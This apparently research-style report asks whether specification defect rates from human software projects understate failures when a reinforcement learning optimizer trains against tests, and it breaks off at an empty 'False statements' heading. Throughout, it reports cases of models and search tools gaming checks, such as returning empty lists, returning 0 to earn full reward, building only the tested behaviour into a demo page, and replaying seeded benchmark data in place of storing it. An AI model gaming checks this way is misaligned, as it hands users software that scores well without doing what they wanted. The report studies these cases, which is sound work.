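# Do software specification defect rates measured with human developers understate failure under a reinforcement learning optimizer?

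## The question and the concepts it needs

A software specification is any statement of what a program must do. It can be a requirements document in ordinary prose, a contract in a formal language, or a suite of tests the program has to pass. Software engineers have counted the faults in specifications for decades. Most of those counts come from projects in which people read the specification, guessed what the customer meant, and asked when they were unsure. AI developers now also use specifications as the scoring rule in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding attempts that score well.

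Can a defect rate measured with human developers predict failures under a reinforcement learning optimizer? Suppose an engineer knows from past projects how often requirements of a certain kind were faulty, and how often those faults led to failures in the finished product. A laboratory then turns similar requirements into tests and trains a model to pass them. The engineer wants to use the earlier rates to predict how often the trained model will write software that passes the tests but isn't what anyone wanted. But those rates were measured with cooperative developers and may partly reflect their cooperation.

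### Intent, defects and rewards

Intent is what the people who commissioned the software want, including what they never wrote down. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that intent has no authoritative recorded form, because once somebody writes part of it down, that text belongs to the requirements and may already be wrong. Some intent is tacit, because people judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they state the rule behind it. Some intent does not exist yet. For example, a manager may start to want human approval only after an automated agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

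A specification defect is a place where the specification departs from intent. The specification may be ambiguous: "prioritize VIP traffic", an example from Krentsel and colleagues, can mean different things to networking and billing teams. It may be incomplete, as when a request for a program that can "put and get values" doesn't say whether the values must survive a crash. It may be false, like a payroll rule with an outdated tax rate. Or it may be too strict and reject solutions its writers would have accepted. Formal specifications can have the same defects. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), an environment for testing how well language models translate programming problems into formal conditions, one model had to express that two numbers share no divisor greater than 1. It wrote that they must not both be even, which wrongly accepts 3 and 6. On a different problem, another model wrote a condition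 so elaborate that it rejected correct answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, a rule for choosing actions. For a coding model, the actions are pieces of program text. The policy attempts each task several times, and a checker, usually a test suite, gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then updates the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Over many rounds, this amounts to an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure.

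Reward hacking usually means that a policy earns reward through behaviour that defeats the intent behind the checker. Krentsel and colleagues use a pair of cases to distinguish it from an ordinary bug that slips past the tests. In the first, a program contains a race condition, a fault in which two operations interfere because they run at the same moment, and the tests miss this slip. In the second, an agent hacks the reward by removing the locks that prevent such interference, because the program then runs faster and scores better. The difference matters for prediction because slips occur as often as programmers err, whereas hacks occur as often as a search finds openings that raise the reward.

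A test suite is itself a specification, so a gap in the tests is a specification defect even if the written requirements are flawless. Krentsel and colleagues instead distinguish a "requirement gap", where the written requirements differ from the intent, from an "evaluation gap", where tests let through a violation of those requirements. The wider definition, which counts tests as specification, is more practical for a model in training because a requirement that no test enforces has no effect on the reward.

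### A list in ascending order

A specification might consist of one sentence, "Return a list in ascending order." A programmer given this sentence and the numbers 3, 1, 2 will return 1, 2, 3, without needing to be told to keep the numbers. But an empty list also satisfies the specification. Ascending order means that for any two positions *i* and *j* with *i* < *j*, the element at *i* is no greater than the element at *j*. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so the condition holds.

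People who write formal specifications know well that a sorting specification must require more than sorted output. *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012) gives a sorting program a postcondition, the condition that must hold when it finishes, with two parts: the array is in non-decreasing order, and it has kept all the values of the original. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) discusses a function that sorts only the elements at positions divisible by three and leaves the others unchanged. The function's specification also requires the output to be a permutation of the input. Without that clause, a program could write zeros into every third position and still meet the other two conditions.

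Tests can have the same gap. A suite might feed the program a hundred unsorted lists and check only that no element of the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, and ten thousand more lists wouldn't help, because no test checks that the output contains the input's elements. Comparing the output with a stored answer (1, 2, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2) excludes the empty list, but a program that has memorized the stored answers and sorts nothing else would still pass. A better suite would generate fresh inputs and check both order and contents.

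*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports a very similar case from an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs of GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty code by breeding variants of it and favouring those that pass more tests. The researchers gave GenProg a sorting program with a bug and tests that measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to people writing test cases "with human coders in mind". They picked the story as one of 32 from 90 submissions because it was surprising, so it is good evidence that such a thing can happen but no evidence of how often.

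The example does show a problem with the human figures. The one-sentence specification has the same defect whoever receives it, but the defect causes no failure with the programmer, so a later search of the failure records would not find it. The same omission led GenProg to produce a sorting program that discards its input.

### What a model reads and what scores it

A model can encounter a specification as a text or as a checker. The text may be a task description, a bug report or a set of instructions. A reader can interpret it generously or narrowly, and a language model that has learned from human writing may well interpret it generously. A checker runs the finished work and returns a score. It makes only the comparisons its writers put into it, so requirements they took for granted do not affect the score.

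Both forms appear in the training runs that Tan (2026) describes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Tan trained a small open model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that code meets a formal contract. Each prompt gave the model the contract and a prose description of the problem, so it had a fair statement of the intent. The reward came only from the software tools and was 1 for a program that built and verified, 0.1 for one that built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. A separate check guarded against attempts to weaken the contract. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result be zero or more, and the trained model received the full reward by returning 0.

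Average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 2.2% to a best value of 58.1% in that run. The whole rise should not be credited to either empty contracts or skill, because Tan looked closely at only the five validation prompts that the system had logged, and the average also includes partial credit for code that merely builds.

Tan's tasks came from a collection that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues presented in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), where they tested existing language models on it without further training. They inspected a sample of the successful programs by hand and judged that roughly 9% of the contracts behind them were too weak and a further 15% were poorly translated from another language. Where a Dafny contract was weak, the models gave trivial solutions. Bursuc and colleagues regard these as correct because a faulty contract still defines a valid task,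 though not the one its writers intended. On one group of problems, adding the prose description to the prompt did not significantly improve the success rate. However, that rate measures how often the verifier accepts a program, so it could not have shown whether the programs had come closer to the intent.

Code can pass the checker without meeting the task text even when no training is involved. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an existing data table for web pages, and the task text insisted on a library of reusable parts. The 222 tests checked only how the table behaved on a demonstration page, because a component of this kind has no visible behaviour until a page displays it. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve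 other runs the agents could run the tests as they worked, and eleven of these ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had built some of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or absent. One run delivered no library at all. Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because a proper library would pass every test. But the suite was an incomplete statement of what they wanted, because no test checked reusability. The experiment covered only one task and eighteen runs, so it does not establish how common the pattern is.

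ImpossibleBench uses a more direct design. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), it alters a coding task's tests so that they conflict with the task description, then measures whether agents exploit the tests, which they can pass only by departing from the description.

The older defect counts mostly cover documents that people read. Applying such a count to training means replacing the reader with an optimizer's search and the document with a checker. The checker may inherit the document's defects, happen to resolve some of them, and add new ones.

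### Where the worry comes from

The best-known statement of the general problem is DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, in which they include the training environment as well as the reward, and not the learning algorithm, which worked as it should. They add that a very good algorithm may exploit a slight misspecification that a poorer one would never find. If so, the number of failures that a given specification produces depends partly on the strength of the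 optimizer.

Economics gives another reason for the same worry. Incomplete-contract theory starts from the observation that no contract can provide for every contingency. In a 2018 paper on incomplete contracting and AI alignment, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took up a point that legal scholars and other behavioural scientists had made to economists. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because a great deal of structure outside the contract supports them, including terms implied by culture and law. A contract to paint a house need not forbid painting over the windows, because custom already does and a court would very likely agree. A reward function also has gaps, but no court or custom fills them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could replicate the reasoning people use to connect an incomplete contract with this outside structure. On their account, a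 defect rate from a human project describes a specification together with the norms around it, so there is no particular reason to expect the same rate without those norms.

Krentsel and colleagues come closest to applying this to software. They suggest that human developers may be less prone to exploit omissions because they read requirements with context that the document leaves out, such as knowledge of the field, a shared history with the customer and engineering common sense. Their central case is a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name. An optimizer meant to speed it up achieved about six times the throughput by keeping a seed number and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values from it, so the store no longer kept the data its clients supplied. The requirements did not include keeping that data, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not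 thought to include it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of similar episodes, draws a sharper contrast between people and models. People tend to understand why they are pursuing an objective. In the episodes it collects, the models' knowledge made their exploits more sophisticated, although one might have hoped that training on human writing would lead them to behave as people do. Because the collection covers exploits, it leaves out cases in which a model behaved sensibly.

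*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) proposes that a set of labelled reward hacks is also a set of specification failures, and is therefore useful to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. No single work appears to extend this argument to the defect rates recorded in human projects. This report combines those records with separate evidence on how people read specifications and how optimizers exploit them.

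### Three possible answers

Defect rates measured with human developers may be too low because developers repair many specification defects as they read, sometimes without noticing, and a repaired defect causes no failure that could be traced back to it. A reinforcement learning optimizer searching against a checker makes no such repairs, and may eventually try readings of the specification that no developer would consider.

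Defect rates measured with human developers may also overstate failure under an optimizer. Much of the trouble that faulty specifications cause among people is misunderstanding, whereas a checker applies only one interpretation. A test that is too strict withholds reward from good work, but it does not by itself give the policy a false solution to learn. A gap in the specification also earns the policy nothing if none of its attempts reach it, however obvious the gap is to a reader.

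The error may instead run in different directions for different defects. The missing clause in the sorting example does no harm when a programmer writes the code, but it leads GenProg to fail badly. An ambiguous sentence that two teams read differently, on the other hand, may do no harm under an optimizer once a test has fixed the right meaning. In that case no single factor could correct the old figures, and anyone making a forecast would need separate factors for ambiguous, incomplete, false and over-strict requirements.

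## How specification defects have been counted

Engineers have measured faulty specifications in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both produce percentages. The document defect rate comes from examining the specification itself. Reviewers read the requirements, or auditors read the tests, and report the share they consider defective. The traced failure rate is the share of failures in testing or use that engineers trace back to the specification.

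The traced failure rate can change while the document defect rate stays the same. In a hypothetical project, the specification has 1,000 requirements, of which 100 are defective. The developers correct 80 of these as they work, the other 20 cause one failure each, and programming mistakes cause another 180 failures. The document defect rate is 100 in 1,000 and the traced failure rate is 20 in 200, so both are 10%. If the developers had corrected none of the defects, the document defect rate would still be 10%, but the traced failure rate would be 100 in 280, or about 36%. Fewer programming mistakes would also raise the traced failure rate. With 30 instead of 180, it would be 20 in 50, or 40%, even with the same specification.

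A traced failure rate therefore leaves out every defect that readers repaired. A document defect rate also depends on readers, even though inspectors don't have to build anything. Inspectors fill in meanings as they read, and they cannot report a defect they have resolved without noticing.

### A missile-defence specification and a student exercise

In 1976 Bell and Thayer, two researchers at the defence contractor TRW, published figures of both kinds in *Software Requirements*. They studied a ballistic missile defence system of about a million machine instructions. Its software specification ran to 2,500 pages, with roughly 8,248 requirement and supporting paragraphs. Two major reviews, in 1973 and 1975, produced 722 reports describing 972 distinct problems, or about 12 per hundred paragraphs. A control board checked that each reported problem was real. The share of defective paragraphs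 may have been lower, because one paragraph can contain several problems and the categories included acceptable changes to the requirements.

The count also depended on which deficiencies reviewers chose to report. According to Bell and Thayer, reviewers reported only those that could cause major or catastrophic trouble in the finished system, because putting a criticism in writing and then defending it was psychologically difficult. In both reviews, incorrect requirements, including overly restrictive ones, made up more than 30% of the problems. Unclear requirements fell from 25.4% of the problems in 1973 to 9.3% in 1975.

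For the traced failure rate, Bell and Thayer cite an earlier study of errors found in code. In large, complex systems, as many as 12% of those errors came from the requirements and stayed hidden until testing. This percentage matches the 12 problems per hundred paragraphs only by coincidence, because that figure measures the density of problems in a document, not a share of the errors found in code.

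Tracing an error also requires someone to decide where it began, and on the missile project this was the developers who corrected it. In the same earlier study of four large projects, missing logic was the most common type of error in testing, at 8.0% to 17.8% of all reported problems. Bell and Thayer thought it virtually impossible to determine afterwards how many of these errors a fuller specification would have prevented. If a requirement leaves out a case and the programmer then leaves it out too, the omission may be recorded as a programming error.

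Their second example was much smaller. In a graduate class at UCLA, Barry Boehm had one team of students write requirements for a student employment system and another team design the system from them. Senior TRW staff thought the 48-page specification was better than most. The design team filed 20 problem forms, which described 32 problems. Boehm sat in on the meetings and estimated that there were more than 50, and his notes listed several times that number, though some entries may have been duplicates. The specification therefore had two problems for every three pages by the design team's count, or more than one per page by Boehm's estimate.

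The students mostly did not flag open-ended phrases such as "etc." and "including but not limited to". Bell and Thayer suspected that these caused no trouble because the team stopped at a preliminary design and never had to decide what the phrases covered. They also warned that good records exist only for disciplined projects. In a typical project of the time, programmers made decisions about the requirements as they saw fit and told one another informally. These informal fixes left no data, which may have given the impression that requirements were not a problem.

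### Five years of defects at Bosch

*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, uses a fuller record. It covers a project at the car-parts maker Bosch to develop a voltage converter for hybrid vehicles, in which the team logged 588 defects in its system requirements over four and a half years. Engineers found 509 of them in requirements reviews, always with a system tester present, and 79 in later phases. Langenfeld and colleagues sorted the defects by the quality each requirement lacked, following a published standard for requirements documents.

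| Class of defect | Found in review | Found later | Share found later | Average hours to fix, if found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 15% | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 12% | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 72 | 3 | 4% | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 15% | 11 |
| Not traceable | 35 | 10 | 22% | 4 |
| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 29% | 29 |
| All, including one "not ranked" | 509 | 79 | 13% | – |

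The project ended with around 2,000 system requirements, so the log holds about 29 defects per hundred requirements. This is only a rough document defect rate, because the requirements kept changing while the defects accumulated. The 79 later defects don't give a traced failure rate either, because the log has no total for failures of every kind, and more than a third of those defects came up in further requirements work or design reviews. The classification was also uncertain, since a second person who classified 16 of the reports agreed with the first on 75% of them.

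The log shows which defects reviewers tend to miss. Inconsistencies were few, but nearly a third of them escaped review, and the worst took 86 hours to fix because it involved 16 requirements spread over several documents. Seven of the 22 calculation mistakes also escaped review and surfaced late. All seven were a wrong sign or comparison symbol, which a reviewer has little reason to question when the formula looks plausible.

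Wording defects followed a different pattern. Reviewers reported 85 of them, and none were found in any later phase. Either the reviews caught them all or the ones they missed did no noticeable harm. Langenfeld and colleagues expected most kinds of wording defect to do little or no damage, because readers take the requirement's intended meaning instead of its literal one. One requirement called for the control unit to reach a certain voltage, when the writer meant the unit's output. Another called for a voltage "before" a time had elapsed, when it should have called for it "at the latest when" the time elapsed. An engineer would understand what both requirements meant, but a test that followed the second literally would fail a converter that reached its voltage exactly at the deadline.

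They worried more about the 12 ambiguous wordings. "Average" is ambiguous if nobody specifies which samples to include, and the wrong choice gives a number that looks reasonable. Such a defect can cause a failure that nobody recognises, so the failure is missing from a traced failure rate.

### Ambiguities that readers resolve without reporting

To count the defects readers miss, an experimenter has to know in advance which defects the document contains. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues came close to this in *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*. They wrote requirements for the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, and listed 57 defects in them: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. Teams of two or three students at two German universities then spent at least 100 hours each turning the prose into a formal model that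 a computer could run, with instructions to report every defect they noticed. At the end, the experimenters went through the list with each team and checked what the team's model did for each defect. They later inspected the models as well.

At Kaiserslautern, the teams could put questions to the document's author, who played the customer. An average team reported 14% of the ambiguities and 39% of the omissions, or about five of each. The document contained nearly three times as many ambiguities as omissions, but anyone who had only the reports would conclude that the numbers were equal.

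Kamsties and colleagues found that a team settled 57% of the unreported ambiguities correctly without asking, and interviews showed that the students often had not recognised them as ambiguous. In such cases of unconscious disambiguation, the inspector doesn't report the defect and the finished model works, so the defect appears in neither the document record nor the failure record. Teams silently resolved only 16% of omissions.

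Those two averages come from two teams. Kamsties and colleagues dropped a third team because its model was too sketchy and set aside a fourth because it had reported only the problems it thought it could not solve. The fourth team resolved 23 of the 38 ambiguities without reporting them, much like the others, but it also resolved 7 of the 13 omissions that way. It seems that readers can also repair many omissions without reporting them if they choose not to ask.

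The same two teams also silently resolved 20% of the ambiguities incorrectly, turning an unclear statement into a precise, false one. At Munich, where a clash of holidays left no time for questions, the figure was 37%. The comparison between the universities is suggestive at most. Kamsties and colleagues call the difference significant, but the p-values they report for it are close to 0.5, far above the 0.05 threshold, and the universities used different modelling languages.

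Even the list of 57 depended on readers. The experimenters compiled it from their own review and the students' questions, so it could not include an ambiguity that everyone had resolved the same way without noticing.

Under-reporting may partly explain why ambiguity ranks so much higher among practitioners than in defect logs. For *Practitioners' perceptions on requirements smells*, Gentili and Falessi (2025) interviewed ten experienced software staff at the Italian arm of MBDA, a missile manufacturer, and then surveyed 58 people there. Respondents divided 100 points among ten kinds of defect, once for frequency and once for severity. Ambiguity came first on both, followed by incompleteness for frequency and unverifiability for severity. In the Bosch log, only 48 of 588 defects (8%) are ambiguities. But the companies and definitions differ, and the survey rankings depend on which problems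 people remember, which may be the ones that led to long arguments.

According to one interviewee, a specification expert also filters the requirements before the development team sees them, so the developers meet fewer defects than the expert did. In the survey, 87% agreed that the perceived frequency of a defect varies with role or project phase. A count taken among developers therefore excludes defects that were fixed before the requirements reached the team.

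### Tests that reject correct work

Boehm's students complained that their specification required exactly three data files when other arrangements would have worked. Tests can be too strict in the same way. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of tasks built from real problem reports in open-source software. A model receives the report and the existing code and must write a fix. Hidden tests, taken from the change that originally solved the problem, then grade the fix.

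In one task, the report described a function that ignored one of its settings. The project's developers discussed this and decided to withdraw the setting with a warning. The test requires the exact text of that warning, but the report doesn't mention a warning at all. The developers had settled what the report left out by talking to one another, and the model saw none of that discussion.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left too much open. These are document defect rates from a random sample, but they are somewhat high because one objection out of three was enough to flag a task. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the tasks that no reviewer had flagged.

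Human reviewers had thus already approved all 500 tasks when OpenAI re-examined the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious defects in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. One test file, for example, imports a helper function by a name that does not appear in the description, so a working fix without that function fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for, and another 5.1% had other defects.

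The 59.4% figure is a poor guide to the benchmark as a whole. Over-strict tests make models fail, so a sample chosen for failure will contain an unusually high number of them. The figure is closer to a traced failure rate than to a document defect rate, because the auditors started from failures and looked for faults in the specification. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also warns against applying the rate to the full benchmark.

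If the auditors were right about those 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of the 500 are defective. The audit sets no upper limit, because nobody examined the other 362 and a model passing a task does not prove that the tests are fair. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the task did not state.

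Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the rate for all of SWE-bench Verified. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and counted a task as over-strict only if both models judged it so. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the whole benchmark, including 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of these submissions had solved. Auditing only hard tasks will therefore give a far higher rate than auditing all of them.

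Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the over-strict tests and regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because loosened tests can also accept incorrect fixes. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, has similar problems. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, called 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and called 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. That figure is correctly calculated as a share of all 731 tasks, but it leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed. It also covers more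 than over-strict tests. The engineers gave weak tests, which make the reverse error of accepting wrong solutions, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured that error.

OpenAI partly blames the source material, which open-source contributors wrote for one another, often during long discussions. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *TestJack* (2026) reports unclear requirements in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (25.7%), even though the DeepSWE task descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed.

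*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro, used both inspection and failure tracing on the same tasks. For the inspection, an AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix without running anything. After a human auditor reviewed the results, 161 tasks were flagged. For the tracing, strong coding agents attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was due to the agent or the task. Tracing flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which inspection had missed. In one of these, two agents followed the instructions and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference fix removes ".app".

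These flags were suspicions, and engineers later rejected many of them. An earlier round of the project had also already revised hundreds of the tasks. Still, the small overlap suggests that inspectors miss some defects until somebody writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Dan and colleagues eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs fixed only the grading machinery or stated a fact about the test environment.

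These audits also don't count gaps that a careful reader could fill. Aggarwal and Hu did not count a test as defective if it added only what "a careful reader would infer", such as a standard type of error or a pattern already present in the code. OpenAI likewise did not count ambiguity that a developer could resolve by studying nearby code and the project's conventions. These exclusions suit a benchmark meant for capable programmers, but they leave tasks with incomplete descriptions out of the defect counts.

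## How human readers repair a faulty specification

The benchmark auditors did not count gaps that a careful reader could fill. Such gaps rarely cause trouble on an ordinary project, because somebody fills them. A developer may choose a sensible meaning without noticing that the requirement was unclear. A developer who does notice can infer the intent from the rest of the document and knowledge of the field, or ask the customer. If the guess is wrong, a tester or user complains and the developer changes the program. Charitable reading means interpreting a specification by its likely intent, and filling gaps or correcting errors to match. Much of the information this requires is outside the document.

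Human readers repair some faults in a specification by talking to each other. Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017), in *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, surveyed staff at a large engineering company based in Germany about their most recent projects. Respondents who needed to know the requirements for their own work used the written specification in 23 of 31 projects, meetings or workshops in 29, and personal talks in 27. Respondents who had helped to specify requirements reported that only 15 of their 31 projects had put every identified requirement in writing. Some explained that a rough direction was enough, because experts would clarify the details during implementation. The defect rate from such a project partly reflects how well the people working on it talked to one another.

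### Ambiguity that does no harm

The requirement that a product "shall show the weather for the next 24 hours" has two grammatical readings, as Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) point out in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*. The product could show a forecast, or it could show the current weather continuously for a day, though hardly anyone would build the second version.

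Other requirements take more specialised knowledge to interpret. "Generate a dial tone" is clear to engineers working on one country's telephone system but ambiguous in an international system, because countries have conflicting standards for the tone. Kamsties, Berry and Paech therefore call a requirement ambiguous only if it still has several meanings for a reader who knows the rest of the document, the field and how software is made. In one document they cite, ambiguities that depended on context outnumbered purely linguistic ones by 54 to 4.

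In 2006, Chantree, Nuseibeh and colleagues made a related distinction between "innocuous" (harmless) ambiguities, which readers all interpret the same way, and "nocuous" (harmful) ones, which they interpret differently. An experimenter can test for harm by giving the text to several people and comparing their interpretations. But this only measures agreement between readers, so if they all misunderstand the customer in the same way, the ambiguity will look harmless even though the software will be wrong.

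### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) provides a detailed case for examining how much ambiguity readers repair on a real project. A contractor began work on a data-processing system in December 2007. About 80 people spent more than 40,000 hours on it in total, against an original estimate of 10,000. An independent team then ran acceptance tests, which decide whether a customer should take delivery, and found over 100 blocking problems. The project was cancelled in May 2009. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of the problems.

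The requirements were ambiguous. De Bruijn and Dekkers gave a sample of 102 of the 279 requirements to two requirements engineers and a software engineer who knew nothing about the project. Over two and a half days, each of them wrote down the most fitting interpretation of every requirement. They then met to compare interpretations, and had to support any claimed difference with an argument or an example. They agreed on 36 requirements, but found two meanings in 41 and three in 25, for a total of 66 requirements with more than one interpretation.

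Two other reviewers went through the same sample with a checklist of linguistic ambiguities and flagged about 80% of it. Everyone on the panel had understood more than two dozen of the flagged requirements in the same way, which de Bruijn and Dekkers compare to innocuous ambiguity. One of these requirements was for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". The panel sensibly took this to mean the difference between the two values as a percentage. But a programmer also has to decide whether to divide by the old value or the new one, and whether to show a fall as a negative number. De Bruijn and Dekkers expected some ambiguity to remain that the panel had not considered. Readers can therefore agree on the general meaning of a requirement and still miss choices that only come up when somebody writes the code or a test.

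De Bruijn and Dekkers next looked for the causes of the test failures. The testers had reported 256 issues, of which 109 were both serious and related to the requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers examined 40 of these, choosing 35 at random and five because they seemed likely to stem from ambiguity. They blamed ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of the requirement and the testers had rejected it because of another. The dispute also had to be more than a preference for a different design, and one that clearer wording could have prevented.

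| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| Missing requirement | 5 |
| Feature present, but testers did not know of it | 3 |
| Testers' problem could not be reproduced | 3 |
| Ambiguous requirement | 1 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |

The one failure due to ambiguity concerned a requirement that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame". The contractor spent about 550 hours, or 2% of the budget overrun, making them faster, and even then nobody had settled what speed would be acceptable.

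The figures of 66 of 102 and 1 of 40 don't show that people repaired nearly all the ambiguities, because the first is a share of requirements and the second is a share of serious failures, and the project had plenty of other failures to fill the second sample. Still, if most of the 66 disagreements had survived into the software, more of them should have appeared among the 40 issues, especially since five of those issues were chosen as likely cases. The developers and testers had little contact with each other, so they must often have reached compatible readings separately. The contractor also knew from the start that the requirements were unclear and held workshops with the customer, which the panel of three did not have.

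Some of the vagueness was also deliberate. One requirement was that users be able to control the application by keyboard as well as by mouse, but the contractor was free to choose which keys did what. The contractor built the keyboard controls, but the testers did not find them and complained that they were missing. A customer can leave such things open because a contractor will usually choose something usable.

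### Omissions that look like programming errors

"Incorrect implementation" was by far the largest category, with 27 issues. The contractor had acknowledged the behaviour in these issues as undesirable, so they had prompted the least discussion. De Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of them for missed ambiguities. They found none, but were surprised that 9 of the 13 matched no written requirement. In those 9, the testers had asked for improvements or commented on design choices. The contractor thought the requests reasonable, accepted them as bugs without much discussion, and had fixed most of them by the time of the study.

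This is also charitable reading, though it happens after a test has failed. The developer sees what the testers want, agrees that the software should do it, and doesn't insist on the specification's literal wording. The issue log then records a programmer's mistake, although no document had specified the behaviour.

The effect on a traced failure rate can be large. Under the original labels, the specification caused six of the 40 issues (15%), one through an ambiguity and five through missing requirements. Adding the nine relabelled issues raises the total to 15 (38%). If the 14 issues that nobody rechecked divided in the same proportion, the total would be about 25 (62%). This projection is rough because de Bruijn and Dekkers do not say how they chose the 13 issues that were rechecked.

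All of these higher figures also rest on the assumption that the testers wanted what the customer wanted. De Bruijn and Dekkers would reclassify the nine issues as requests for new features. Whether those features were omissions from the specification or additions by the testers depends on whether the customer had taken them for granted or had never cared about them. Readers cannot tell which from the issue log, because the contractor was willing to fix the software and so nobody had a reason to argue about who was responsible. Bell and Thayer had the same difficulty with missing program logic in the 1970s. Traced failure rates are therefore likely to understate omissions in particular, even for the human projects they come from.

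### Searching for ambiguities that did damage

One project might be unusual, but *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, in *Requirements Engineering*, ed. Doerr and Opdahl, 2013) examined 40 more, all from one department of a large financial institution in the Netherlands. A program scanned each project's requirements for words and phrases that might cause ambiguity, such as "appropriate" and "where necessary". In its most sensitive setting, it produced about three remarks per requirement. Philippo and colleagues found no correlation between the density of these remarks and whether a project exceeded its budget.

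This evidence is weaker than it might seem. The program detects suspicious words, whether or not they would confuse a reader. Projects go over budget for many reasons, and a project can stay within budget and still deliver the wrong software. Philippo and colleagues also started with requirements from 112 projects but could match only 40 of those projects to financial records. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

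They also repeated de Bruijn and Dekkers' tracing exercise on a different project, the introduction of a document management system with 205 requirements. They applied the same four conditions to a random sample of 100 of the 389 reported defects and concluded that ambiguity had not caused more defects during testing. They did not regard ambiguity as harmless everywhere, however, because after interviewing four practitioners they listed nine factors that raise or lower its risk.

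In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) objected that a random sample of defects may miss the rare ambiguity that does serious damage. They also suspected that the earlier projects had dealt with their ambiguities through ordinary inspections and discussions. So they looked for ambiguities that most people don't know exist, and that would therefore not come up in a discussion. One example is the placement of "only". "The system only logs failed payments" could mean that it does nothing else with failed payments, or that it logs no other payments. Other types involve pronouns and plurals.

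*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) reports how many persistent ambiguities were found in three industrial specifications. There was one every 15 pages on average, ranging from one every 3 pages to one every 56. The chief requirements engineer of each project reviewed the ones that seemed likely to do the most harm, and none had caused expensive damage. The engineers on each project seemed to have all chosen the same meaning without realising they had a choice. Ribeiro concluded that for these three projects it would have been cheapest not to look for the ambiguities.

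Ribeiro and Berry tried hard to refute the earlier findings, which makes their result more persuasive than another random sample would have been. The interviews could reveal only so much, though, because a project's chief engineer belongs to the group whose shared reading is in question. If the whole group had misunderstood the customer in the same way, the chief engineer might well have considered the matter settled. Three projects also provide little evidence of how common a rare disaster is.

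### False statements

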